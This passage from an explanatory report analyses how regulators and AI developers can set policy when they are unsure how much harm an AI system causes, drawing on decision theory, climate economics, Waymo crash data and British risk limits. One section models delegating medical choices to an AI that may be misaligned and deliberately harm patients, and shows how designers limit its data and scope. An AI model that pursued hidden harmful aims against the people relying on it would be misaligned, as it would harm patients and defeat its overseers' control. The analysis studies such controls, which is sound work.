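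Both totals rise in a straight line with H, so each rule only requires comparing one value of H with the break-even harm of 100. Expected cost uses the average H, maximin uses the top of the range, and minimax regret uses the midpoint. Manski says that when the better policy is unknown, such a rule can show at most that a choice is reasonable; it cannot show that the choice is optimal.

### Objections to each rule

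Calculating expected cost requires probabilities, and Dominitz and Manski say that researchers often have little credible basis for choosing them. Treating every possibility as equally likely is not neutral, because the result depends on how the analyst lists the possibilities. An analyst could express the same ignorance by assuming that every value of H from 40 to 400 is equally likely, or that every reporting share from 5% to 50% is equally likely. Under the first assumption, H averages 220 and strict prevention is clearly better. Under the second, H averages about 102 and the two policies almost tie.

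A decision often needs only a rough probability. When H is either 40 or 400, the regulator only has to judge whether the chance of 400 is above or below one in six. A regulator who wants low losses on average and chooses tolerance is implicitly judging that the chance is lower, even if they refuse to give a probability.

Under maximin, the choice depends entirely on the top of the range, which is often the figure with the least evidence behind it. Suppose that H lies between 1 and 101. Maximin favours strict prevention because its worst total is 65.05, compared with 65.55 for tolerating residual harm. Strict prevention can lower the total by at most 0.5, but it could raise it by 49.5. The statistician Leonard Savage criticised this pessimism in 1951 and proposed minimax regret instead. Maximin is easier to defend when the worst outcome would be ruinous, such as bankruptcy for a company, and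 there is good evidence that it could happen.

A stranger problem with minimax regret is that adding an option can change the choice between the others. Suppose that H lies between 40 and 155. The largest regret is 30 for strict prevention and 27.5 for tolerance, so the rule selects tolerance. Now add a total ban that costs 64 and leaves no harm. If H is 155, the ban has the lowest total cost, and the regret of tolerance rises to 31.25. The largest regret of strict prevention is still 30, and that of the ban is 32. Adding the ban therefore changes the choice from tolerance to strict prevention, even though the ban itself is not chosen.

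Whether this is a fault depends on what regret is supposed to measure. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, suggests treating the largest regret as the most compensation that a policymaker might have to pay for a wrong decision. On that view, the ban matters because people harmed under tolerance have a larger complaint if the regulator could have adopted a ban and didn't. But the list should then include only policies that the regulator could actually adopt, because otherwise a lobbyist could change the decision by proposing a policy that nobody wants.

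Opocher also reports the criticism that the worst cases behind such guarantees are often implausible. One possible remedy is to recalculate the worst case once the data have ruled out some possibilities.

### How much the rule can matter

Climate policy provides a real example. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026) combines parts of published models into 100 models of the climate and the economy, finds the best policy for each, and tests every policy in every model. The policy with the smallest maximum regret reaches full decarbonisation in 2050. A policy that maximises average welfare, treating every model as equally likely, takes nearly thirty years longer.

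The rule favours fast cuts because emitting too much is usually a worse mistake than emitting too little. Policies that allowed about 500 billion tonnes more carbon than was best had about four times the average regret of policies that allowed that much less than was best. Their largest regret was about fifteen times as high.

However, the choice of rule may not explain the whole gap, because Rennels and colleagues found that minimising average regret also led to full decarbonisation in 2050. If every model has the same weight and both rules measure welfare in the same way, the policy with the lowest average regret should also have the highest average welfare, because the best result available in each model doesn't depend on the policy chosen. They calculated the equal-probability policy separately instead of choosing it from the 100 candidates. Part of the thirty-year gap may therefore come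 from which candidates were on the list, or from how they measured regret.

### Giving different users different policies

So far, the regulator has had to choose one policy for everyone. Manski shows that under minimax regret, a planner can often do better by giving some people one treatment and the rest the other. Let x be the share of users under strict prevention, and suppose that both costs and harm scale with the number of users. With H between 40 and 400, the regret is:

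- 30x if H is 40
- 150(1 − x) if H is 400

Raising x, the share under strict prevention, increases the regret if severity is at the low end of its range, 30x, and reduces the regret if severity is at the high end, 150(1 − x). The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at x = 150/180, or five-sixths. The largest regret is then 25, compared with 30 if everyone is under strict prevention and 150 if everyone is under tolerance. If H is instead between 40 and 125, the best share is about 29%, which reduces the largest regret to 8.8, from 12.5 if everyone is under tolerance.

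Manski compares dividing users between the two policies to not putting all one's eggs in one basket. Some users are certain to get the wrong policy, but the division limits the total loss from error. In this example, maximin leads to strict prevention for everyone, because strict prevention has the lower worst-case total loss for each user. Minimizing expected loss also leads to a single policy for everyone, unless the two policies tie.

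Dividing users is less attractive if some costs are fixed. Suppose that 20 of the 60 for strict prevention goes on building and running a filter, and that the developer must pay this in full however few users the filter covers. The best share of users to cover is still five-sixths, but the largest regret is 28.3, only slightly below the 30 for covering everyone.

The calculation also assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect anybody else. This is roughly true of false medical answers, which mostly harm the person who asked, but not of help with an attack. If the developer assigns accounts at random and one in six has weak safeguards, an attacker who opens ten accounts has an 84% chance of getting at least one of them. The harm might then be almost as large as if every account had weak safeguards.

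Users may also object to getting a worse service than others for no reason. A lottery gives everyone the same chance, and the developer could swap the groups every month. But neither step helps victims who aren't users, such as someone who appears in a fake video. Developers can instead use information about users to decide who gets which version, as Anthropic does when it lets approved organisations use Mythos. That is easier to justify to the people who get the stricter version, but it requires evidence about who is dangerous.

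### Disasters with no upper limit

Maximin and minimax regret require a worst case. The damage from a biological attack has no obvious upper limit, and strict prevention leaves 5% of the harm, so the worst total is unlimited under both policies. Expected cost can still rank the policies if larger disasters are rare enough.

Suppose an AI system creates a 4% yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster, which adds $40 million to the expected harm, H, and each tenfold increase in size makes a disaster ten times less likely. A $10 billion disaster then has a 0.4% chance and adds another $40 million, as does each further tenfold increase. An analyst who ignores disasters above $10 billion gets an H of $80 million and chooses tolerance. One who includes a $100 billion disaster gets $120 million and chooses strict prevention. If each tenfold increase instead made a disaster a hundred times less likely,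 the successive sizes would add $40 million, $4 million, $0.4 million and so on. H would never exceed $45 million, and tolerance would be cheaper whatever cutoff the analyst used.

A probability distribution has a fat tail if the chance of extreme outcomes falls slowly as they get more extreme. Both examples have fat tails, but only in the first does expected harm grow without limit. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that catastrophes can pose a similar problem. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009), the argument has three steps:

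1. Nobody knows exactly how the climate responds to greenhouse gases, so scientists have to estimate it from limited experience.
2. Experience says little about events far outside it. Allowing for this uncertainty fattens the tail, and further learning doesn't remove the problem.
3. If welfare falls without limit as people's consumption approaches zero, the tail can make the expected value of saving a little more for the future infinite.

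Weitzman avoided an infinite answer by putting a finite value on preventing the end of civilisation, much as governments put a value on preventing a death. But the resulting advice depends heavily on that value, which is presumably very large. To illustrate, he drew on 22 studies to suggest a 5% chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the world by more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, though he called these figures "wildly uncertain".

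William Nordhaus, another economist, replied that this result, known as the dismal theorem, depends on special assumptions. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, uses a simplified version to show that a fat tail isn't enough. Let c be consumption, and suppose that its probability density near zero is proportional to cᵏ, so that a smaller k means a fatter tail. Let α measure how strongly people dislike risk. For α above 1, expected welfare is finite only if

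α < k + 2.

Expected utility is finite with k = 1.5 and α = 2.5, but minus infinity with k = 1 and α = 3.5. The theorem's welfare function also has the odd implication that society should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small the chance that it would hit the Earth. Nordhaus thinks it more realistic to treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

Nordhaus pointed out that Weitzman's dismal theorem doesn't include any policies. If no policy could prevent the very worst asteroid strikes, they should have no effect on what governments do, however bad they would be. For risks that policy can affect, he proposed a practical test, which he illustrated with building rules for earthquakes. The analyst finds the best rule for earthquakes with at least a 1% yearly chance, then repeats the analysis with 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the best rule stops changing,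 even rarer earthquakes don't affect the choice, but if it keeps changing, no best rule exists. Nordhaus looked for evidence that climate change was a case with no best policy and found none, though he agreed that rare disasters can be extremely important. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its particulars.

The earthquake test is useful for AI too. In the first disaster example, expected harm keeps changing as the analyst includes larger disasters, but the choice between the two policies changes only once, when the analyst includes the $100 billion disaster. The regulator therefore needs to judge whether a 0.04% yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster is believable and whether the safeguard would prevent it, but doesn't need to know how bad the worst possible attack would be.

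### Precaution has risks too

Many governments have adopted some form of the precautionary principle for threats of this kind. The 1992 Rio Declaration says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions require whoever proposes an activity to prove that it is safe.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to the stronger versions of the precautionary principle because precautions create their own risks. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market protects people from its side effects, but others may die of the disease it would have treated. A principle that forbids any serious risk would forbid both approving the drug and banning it. Sunstein accepts worst-case reasoning for some catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, but he wants regulators to count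 the harm done by the precautions as well.

Blocking biology questions might delay a vaccine, for example, and nobody knows how much such delays cost. Suppose that the cost of strict prevention, including blocked use, is somewhere between 40 and 120 instead of exactly 60. The break-even harm is then anywhere from 60 to 220. If any cost in this range can occur with any H, the worst totals and largest regrets become:

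| Range of H | Worst total, strict prevention | Worst total, tolerance | Largest regret, strict prevention | Largest regret, tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 400 | 140 | 230 | 90 | 170 |
| 40 to 125 | 126.25 | 78.75 | 90 | 32.5 |

With H between 40 and 125, tolerance is now the better choice under maximin. Strict prevention came out ahead before only because the calculation left out the possibility that strictness itself would have very bad consequences. With H between 40 and 400, strict prevention is still the better choice under both rules, but the best divided policy covers about 65% of users instead of 83%.

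Expected cost changes less. If strict prevention costs 80 on average, it is better when H averages more than 140. With a 70% chance that H is 40 and a 30% chance that it is 400, the average is 148, so strict prevention is still better, but its advantage falls from 24 to 4.

### Delegating to an AI whose aims are unknown

An AI system can also make the decisions itself, and its aims may be the main uncertainty. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) models a designer who lets an AI choose which patients get a risky treatment. The treatment is worth +1 to a patient it helps and −1 to a patient it harms. The designer knows what share of each age group would benefit, but not which patients. The AI knows how the patients' data relate to the outcome. The designer doesn't know whether the AI is aligned and tries to help as many patients as possible, or is misaligned and tries to do the most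 harm.

The designer can fix how many patients in each group the AI treats and limit how informative its data are. Each combination of these safeguards has a best case, in which the AI is aligned and the data are as useful as the limits allow, and a worst case, in which a misaligned AI uses the data against the patients. The designer weighs the two cases against each other, and putting all the weight on the worst case would be maximin.

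Suppose that 400 of 900 patients would benefit, and that the designer puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case and 3/8 on the best:

| Policy | Best case | Worst case | Weighted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI picks 400 patients, with unlimited data | +400 | −400 | −100 |
| AI picks 150 patients, with limited data | +150 | −50 | +25 |

In the last row, the limit is that at least a third of any set of patients the AI can single out would benefit. An aligned AI can still find 150 patients who would all benefit. A misaligned AI has to help at least 50 of the 150 it treats, so it does a net harm of 50.

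Fudenberg and Liang find that, with unlimited data, every gain in the best case comes with an equal loss in the worst case. Limiting the number of treatments reduces the size of the possible gain and loss, but it doesn't improve the ratio between them. A designer should use the AI fully if they put less than half the weight on the worst case, and not at all if they put more than half.

Limiting the AI's data can improve the exchange, but the limits should be stricter for some data than for others. In a group where most patients would not benefit, the AI should be free to use data that identify patients who clearly would. The designer may need to withhold data that identify patients the treatment would clearly harm, because a misaligned AI would treat them first. In a group where most would benefit, the reverse applies.

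The designer should also rely on the AI first where the decision is closest, meaning where the share of patients the treatment would help is nearest the break-even point. In one example, the treatment would help 4 in 9 patients aged 18 to 39, 7 in 10 aged 40 to 75, and 1 in 10 of the oldest group. As designers become more cautious, they should stop relying on the AI for the oldest patients first and the youngest last. Treating none of the oldest patients is already right nine times out of ten, so the AI has little to add. The break-even share is one half when harm and benefit are equal in size. When they differ, it is harm/(harm + benefit), which mirrors the earlier threshold for blocking a request.

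The model doesn't allow for systems that are only partly misaligned, as real ones may be. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) does. It finds that delegating particular kinds of problem can be rational even under moderate misalignment, if the AI is accurate enough or can do enough things that people can't, but that delegating everything requires near-perfect alignment.

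Fudenberg and Liang also consider only a single round of decisions, so the designer can't learn from the results whether the AI is aligned. And they assume that the designer knows what share of each group would benefit, but poor measurement makes that share uncertain. If the treatment might help anywhere from 40% to 80% of patients aged 40 to 75, the designer doesn't know whether it would be better, without the AI, to treat all of them or none.

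## Should use be allowed in order to learn how harmful it is?

The decision rules in the previous section take as given the range of harm that fits the evidence. A regulator can sometimes narrow that range first, either by paying for research while a restriction stays in place or by allowing some use and observing the results. Allowing use exposes people to the harm in the meantime, so doing it in order to learn makes sense only if the evidence could change the policy.

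### What is the information worth?

Suppose again that H is 40 with a probability of 70% and 400 with a probability of 30%. Without further evidence, strict prevention has the lower expected cost, at 67.4 a year. A regulator who knew H in advance would choose tolerance at 40, for a total of 32, and strict prevention at 400, for a total of 80, which averages 0.7 × 32 + 0.3 × 80 = 46.4. Knowing H would therefore save 21 a year on average, which is the most that any study of H could be worth.

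All of that saving comes from the case where harm is mild, because learning that harm is severe would only confirm the choice of strict prevention. If the regulator already knew that H was above the break-even harm of 100, learning the exact figure would save nothing.

New information is also useless if the policy can no longer change when it arrives. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open its *option value*. Suppose that a study will establish H by the end of the first year, whichever policy is in force. The expected costs are:

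| Policy in the first year | Cost in the first year | Yearly cost afterwards, if the regulator can switch | Yearly cost afterwards, if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict prevention | 67.4 | 46.4 | 67.4 |
| Tolerance | 91.4 | 46.4 | 91.4 |

Being able to lift a restriction is worth 21 a year here, and being able to withdraw a release is worth 45. Withdrawal is worth more because tolerating a severely harmful system loses 150 a year more than restricting it would, while restricting a mildly harmful system loses only 30 a year more than tolerating it would.

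Irreversibility can justify waiting even when release looks better today. Suppose the chance of severe harm is only 10%. The expected loss is then 51.8 a year under tolerance and 63.8 under strict prevention. If release is permanent, a regulator who releases now faces an expected loss of 51.8 every year. One who waits for the study faces 63.8 in the first year and an average of 36.8 a year after that. Waiting therefore adds 12 to the expected loss in the first year and reduces it by 15 in every later one. If the regulator could withdraw the release, waiting would add the same 12 but bring no later savings.

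### Does anyone have to use a technology to learn about it?

The study in this example produces its answer whether or not anyone uses the system. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, make a similar assumption. Their model economy has many sectors, and each can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology is harmful, a disaster reveals this at a random time, and the technology then does damage in every sector that uses it. Some of those sectors can't switch back. The damage grows with the technology's quality, because people can do more harm by misusing a more capable tool.

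As time passes without a disaster, society becomes more confident that the technology is safe, and it does so at the same speed however many sectors have adopted it. A sector should switch when the immediate gain in output is greater than

yearly chance of a disaster × chance of being unable to switch back × loss from being stuck.

The least dangerous sectors adopt the technology first, and adoption accelerates once a disaster looks unlikely. Private firms adopt it too quickly because they bear only part of the damage.

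In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the technology has a 20% chance of being harmful. If it is, a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop. One year without a disaster lowers the chance that the technology is harmful to about 19%, and 20 such years lower it to about 8%. The old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new one improves by 2.6% a year, the optimal time to full adoption is about 40 years. At 3.8% a year it is almost 60, because the potential damage also grows faster.

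These periods are illustrations rather than forecasts. They depend partly on the assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so early caution gives up little. The model's formula implies that the least dangerous sectors should switch at once if the new technology starts out more than 25% better.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes instead that harm can be discovered only through use. His model has two periods. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of possible use that the regulator allows, so full use is certain to reveal the harm.

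Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if it is harmful, does damage of 4. If only one period counts, the technology is worth using only when the chance of harm is below 25%. At 30%, full use loses an average of 0.2 in the first period. But there is a 70% chance that the technology proves safe and brings a benefit of 1 in the second period, and the regulator can withdraw it if it proves harmful. Full use is therefore worth 0.5 on average over the two periods. The following table shows how much first-period use is best at different levels of risk, counting both periods equally.

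| Chance that the technology is harmful | Best use without learning | With learning, if the regulator can withdraw it | With learning, if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| 27% | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| 30% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(These figures come from solving the model's payoffs directly, since two of the formulas printed in the 2024 manuscript don't follow from them.)

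The chance to learn from use is a reason to adopt a technology faster whenever the regulator can withdraw it and the risk isn't too high. If the technology can't be withdrawn, an optimistic regulator should restrict use a little, and a slightly pessimistic one should allow more use than it otherwise would.

The two models differ mainly in whether a regulator can learn about harm while waiting to allow use. Acemoglu and Lensman assume it can, which Gans calls "lab learning". The regulator then has no need to expose the public to gather evidence, and should wait if adoption is hard to reverse. But waiting produces no new evidence if only use can reveal the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman made their assumption mostly for simplicity, and they accept that early adoption may help people learn.

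The right assumption depends on the harm. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well when a product behaves the same in the test as in real use, as many drugs and building materials do. They work less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product. For example, AI may demotivate students at first by making their work harder to assess, but later give them new ways to learn. A short trial could miss that benefit. Developers can test in a laboratory what help a model would give with biological weapons, without letting any attacker use it, but they can't test how many people would seek that help.

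### What if only the developer learns?

In both models, the regulator sees the same evidence as everyone else, but developers often know more about their own systems and may not want to share bad news. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, model a firm that learns privately as it develops a technology. The regulator doesn't know whether the firm will learn anything, what it will learn, or how fast. Development is irreversible, and given the same beliefs, the firm would never want to stop before the regulator would.

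Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule with the best worst-case result across all the ways the firm might learn, which is maximin applied to learning. A fixed tax with a hard quota achieves this. The firm pays the tax and may then develop the technology freely up to the quota. The tax is the same however far the firm goes, so it doesn't affect when the firm decides to stop. If the firm gets news bad enough to make it stop before the quota, the regulator would want it to stop too.

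The limit protects against a firm continuing when the evidence of safety has improved, but not enough to justify the risk to society. Suppose the next stage of development is worth 10 to both the firm and society if the technology is safe. If it is harmful, society loses 100, of which the firm bears 20. The firm will go ahead if it puts the chance of harm below about 33%, but society gains on average only if the chance is below about 9%. A firm whose estimate has fallen from 50% to 20% has become more optimistic and will continue, although a regulator with the same evidence would not. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism. They show that under many rules without a hard limit, such as a tax that rises steadily with development, the regulator's losses from it can be unlimited.

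The drawback is that the limit also stops firms with excellent evidence of safety, because the regulator can't tell which firms have such evidence. A regulator who gathers evidence independently should adjust the limit as that evidence changes. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that such adaptive quotas are still the best choice by their standard.

### When is no news good news?

Gans argues for early use on the assumption that full use always exposes harm. In the example with a 30% risk, allowing use is worthwhile only if full use would expose the harm at least 44% of the time. Poor measurement can easily reduce the detection rate below 44%.

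The two-policy example has the same problem. Suppose the regulator allows a year of use under tolerance, and that if harm is severe, the year will reveal it with probability q. If harm is mild, there is no false alarm. After a year in which nothing comes to light, the chance that harm is severe is

0.3(1 − q) ÷ [0.3(1 − q) + 0.7].

If q is 0.9, a quiet year lowers the chance from 30% to 4%. The two policies are equally good at one in six, so tolerance is now better. If q is 0.2, the chance falls only to 26%, and strict prevention is still better. A quiet year changes the decision only if q is above about 0.53.

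On average, the year of use leads to losses 24 higher than strict prevention would have. With q at 0.9, the regulator expects to save 16.5 in the second year and more in each later one, so the total expected savings exceed 24 in the third year. With q at 0.2, a one-year trial also adds 24 to average losses, but it can't change the policy, because the regulator will choose strict prevention whether or not harm comes to light.

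A longer trial could make up for a weak detector. If each year gives an independent 20% chance of discovery, four years without a discovery lower the chance of severe harm to 15%. But those years cost an average of 49 more than strict prevention, and the regulator would not recover this until the tenth year. The yearly chances also may not be independent. If victims don't realise one year that an AI system was involved, they probably won't realise it the next year either, so ten years without a discovery may be little more evidence of safety than one.

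In this example, the regulator can't learn how harmful use is from ordinary incident reports, because reported harm is 20 whether H is 40 or 400. It needs another source of evidence, such as a random sample of conversations.

Even reviewers who recognise every harmful conversation need a large sample to rule out a rare harm. If they check n randomly chosen conversations and find no harm, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. For 3,000 conversations, that is 1 in 1,000. If they recognise only a fifth of harmful conversations, the limit rises to 1 in 200. No sample of practical size would detect an attack that happens once in a billion conversations.

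### What driverless cars have taught

Driverless cars show how much people can learn when they measure harm well. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), published by the American research organisation RAND, describes a model by Kalra and Groves. In one scenario, cars 10% safer than the average human driver went on sale in 2020, became about 90% safer by 2035 and saved 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In another, regulators waited until 2040 for nearly perfect cars, which saved 580,000. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in all 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves examined.

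The result assumes that cars improve faster when they drive more, much like learning through use in Gans's model. It also requires someone to know that the first cars are safer than people, and Kalra said in 2017 that there was no accepted way to establish this. She thought the right threshold was between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, because a backlash after one bad crash could halt the industry. RAND disclosed that her spouse ran a company developing driverless vehicles and said this did not influence the research.

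Driverless cars have been introduced more gradually than in the early scenario. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and then expanded city by city. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two peer-reviewed papers by Kusano and colleagues that compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. The more recent paper, from 2025, covers 56.7 million driverless miles and found that the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. Newer figures use methods from these papers but come from Waymo itself.

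Two other checks use different methods. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, reports its independent study in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of insurance claims, which don't depend on anyone calling the police.

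| Evidence | Driverless miles | Waymo compared with human drivers, per mile |
|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | 80% fewer injury crashes |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | 92% fewer injury claims |
| IIHS | About 50 million | 81% fewer injury crashes |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | 82% fewer injury crashes |

The studies cover many of the same miles, so they aren't four separate confirmations. But they count harm in different ways, and their results are still close.

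Human drivers don't report about a third of injury crashes, and Waymo corrects for this by raising the human rate. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77. Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower.

The IIHS researchers also had to judge which of the companies' reported crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 for Waymo's driverless cars. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. If the researchers had wrongly left out as many Waymo crashes as they counted, Waymo's rate would still be 37% lower than the human rate. By city, the results were 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where data were limited.

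Other criticisms are harder to answer by calculation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that Waymo's driverless cars didn't use freeways during the IIHS study, although 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there. The cars also often travel empty, which reduces injuries without making the driving safer. The findings may not apply to other companies, because they don't publish their mileage. Researchers can't calculate crash rates without it (Axios, *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*, 2026).

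Deaths are rarer than injuries, so measuring them takes far more driving. CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025) argues that firm conclusions will take billions of miles in a wider range of conditions. Results also depend on which drivers the cars are compared with. A report by Impact NYC claims that Waymo's cars have serious crashes more often than New York's existing taxis and other for-hire vehicles. Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, rejects that claim. Waymo's own figures show that its cars have about 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than average drivers. Impact NYC's claim and Waymo's figures can both be true only if for-hire drivers are about twenty times safer than average or the two sources count serious crashes differently.

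Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* also raises an ethical objection. A drug company can't excuse deaths in a trial by saying that people would have died of cancer anyway. Unlike patients in a drug trial, pedestrians don't agree to share the road with a driverless car. Good crash rates weaken this objection only in hindsight, since a regulator has to allow the cars on the road before anyone knows how often they crash.

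### Why chatbots teach less

Regulators can learn from driverless cars because of several features that chatbots mostly lack:

| What helps people learn | Driverless cars | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| A visible event | The car's sensors record a crash | Harm often happens later, out of the developer's sight |
| A duty to report | American operators must report crashes that injure anyone | Developers have to report only a few kinds of harm |
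| A measure of use | Miles driven | Messages, which differ enormously in risk |
| A baseline | Human crash rates on similar roads | Seldom known, because users might have come to harm anyway |

Dividing incidents by use gives a reliable rate only if both cover the same activity. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides automated-vehicle incidents by miles driven in California and gets 1.67 incidents per million miles, not far below the 2.1 police-reported crashes for human drivers. But the incidents include near misses and come from several places, while the miles come only from California. The paper warns against reading much into the comparison. Dividing chatbot incidents by total messages would raise the same problem on a larger scale.

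If little misuse is found in a model's first year, criminals may only be late to start. They may take months to discover what the model can do, or wait until its safeguards are relaxed. False answers are easier to study, because reviewers can check a random sample against reliable sources and nobody is trying to hide them. Allowing use in order to learn about harm is therefore easier to justify for ordinary errors than for deliberate attacks.

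### Releasing in stages

A developer can learn how harmful a system is while limiting the damage by releasing it in stages and checking for harm before each expansion. It can also reverse an expansion, as Waymo did in May 2026 when it paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handled construction sites. According to the Arizona Daily Star's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, federal records showed no incidents involving its cars and freeway construction in Phoenix, so there, at least, the company paused the service before any such incident was recorded.

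We can learn something useful from a staged release of an AI system if the release has a limited group of users, a working detector, and a stopping rule fixed beforehand. Limiting the group reduces the harm. If costs and harm both scale with the number of users, trying tolerance on a tenth of them for a year costs 2.4 more than strict prevention, instead of 24. But a smaller group also produces fewer cases to detect, so small trials suit frequent harms much better than rare disasters. If severe harm would produce an average of 2.3 detectable cases a year under full release, the chance of seeing at least one in a year is 90%. With a tenth of the users, the average falls to 0.23 and the chance to 21%, so a year with no detected cases would not justify tolerance. If full release would produce an average of 23 detectable cases a year, a tenth of the users would be enough for a 90% chance.

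The group also has to resemble the people who will use the system later. A trial with vetted companies can reveal mistakes and accidents, but little about what criminals would do. A developer can instead limit what the system is used for, first allowing the uses where mistakes do the least damage. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that when firms bear only part of the damage, some temporary ban on the most dangerous uses is better than no regulation.

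The developer should test its reviewers before relying on them, for instance by planting harmful conversations and counting how many they find. Suppose that 2 in 1,000 conversations are harmful if harm is mild and 20 in 1,000 if it is severe. The reviewers check a random 1,000, and the developer stops the release if they find at least nine harmful ones. If the reviewers recognise every case, the developer makes the wrong decision less than 1% of the time, whether harm is mild or severe. If they recognise only a fifth of cases, the developer misses severe harm about 98% of the time. A developer who knew the detection rate was this low could stop the release at two cases instead, and would be wrong less than 10% of the time either way. Planted cases may be easier to spot than real ones, so the measured detection rate is probably too high.

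The developer should fix the stopping rule before the trial because stopping becomes harder once customers are paying. Weak optimism is especially dangerous because each month without detected harm gives the developer another reason to expand. The rule should state how many cases of harm end the trial and how large the release may grow before someone outside the company reviews the evidence. It should also require the trial to stop if the detector breaks, because undetected harm could otherwise be mistaken for safety. Koh and Sanguanmoo's quota is a crude version of this rule, and the regulator can raise the quota as independent evidence comes in.

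The stages only work if the developer can halt them, so a company that plans to publish a model's weights has to complete them while it still hosts the model.

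## How do developers and laws decide how much harm to accept?

A stopping rule for a staged release has to specify how much harm is too much, which makes it an *acceptance criterion*. Regulators have set these criteria for nuclear plants and aircraft for decades. AI developers mostly write their own, and they don't state what probability of disaster they would accept.

### The model from older industries

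The Health and Safety Executive, or HSE, regulates most British workplaces. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three regions:

- Above an upper limit, a risk is unacceptable whatever its benefits, apart from exceptional cases.
- Below a much lower limit, a risk is broadly acceptable, and regulators seldom ask for more.
- Between the two, a risk is tolerable if the operator has made it *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). This means reducing it until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it gains.

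The Office for Nuclear Regulation, or ONR, uses these figures for accidents at British nuclear sites:

| Yearly risk | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Death of any one person, on or off the site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| An accident that kills 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

These targets are guidance for inspectors, not law, but ONR will consider shutting down a plant that exceeds an upper limit. The legal duty to reduce risk applies in all three regions. Other industries don't have to use the same limits, because HSE accepts that people tolerate some hazards more readily than others. For American aviation, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites a limit of one in a billion per flight hour for failures that would prevent a safe landing.

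The ALARP test comes from Edwards v. The National Coal Board. HSE explains that the Court of Appeal had to decide whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a coal mine. The court held that the risk must be weighed against the measures needed to remove it. British regulators have never fixed how far a measure's cost must exceed its benefit to be grossly disproportionate.

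Suppose the multiple is three. In the two-policy example, strict prevention costs 50 more than tolerance and removes a further half of the baseline harm, H. An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits favours it when H is above 100. Under ALARP, an operator would have to adopt it when three times the harm prevented is more than 50, so when H is above about 33. If the reported harm is 20, ALARP would require strict prevention when less than 60% of harm is reported, while the ordinary comparison would favour it only when less than 20% is reported. ALARP's bias towards safety therefore gives some protection against underreporting.

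Cost-benefit analysis can justify exposing a few people to a very high risk if enough others gain. The upper limit rules this out. HSE bases the limit on everyone's right to a minimum level of protection. But a limit alone can lead regulators to base decisions on unrealistic worst cases, so HSE combines it with cost-benefit analysis.

HSE says the limits "rarely bite" in practice. Its upper limit for workers is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year, but the rate in British farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) was about 1 in 13,000 in 1999/2000. Public concern can also matter more than the measured risk. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in 1993, Britain began licensing companies that run adventure activities, even though the historical risk of death was low.

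HSE gives only a few examples of outright bans. One is 2-naphthylamine, a chemical that causes cancer and turns easily into vapour, so nobody could be confident of controlling exposure. Anthropic's case for blocking biology queries in Fable 5 was similar, because harmful and harmless requests were so hard to tell apart.

### Why the figures need measurable frequencies

A regulator can check the limit for farm workers by counting deaths, but this doesn't work for an accident that kills 100 people. By the 3/n rule from the previous section, a regulator would need about 300,000 years of combined operation at similar sites without such an accident to show with 95% confidence that the yearly risk is below 1 in 100,000.

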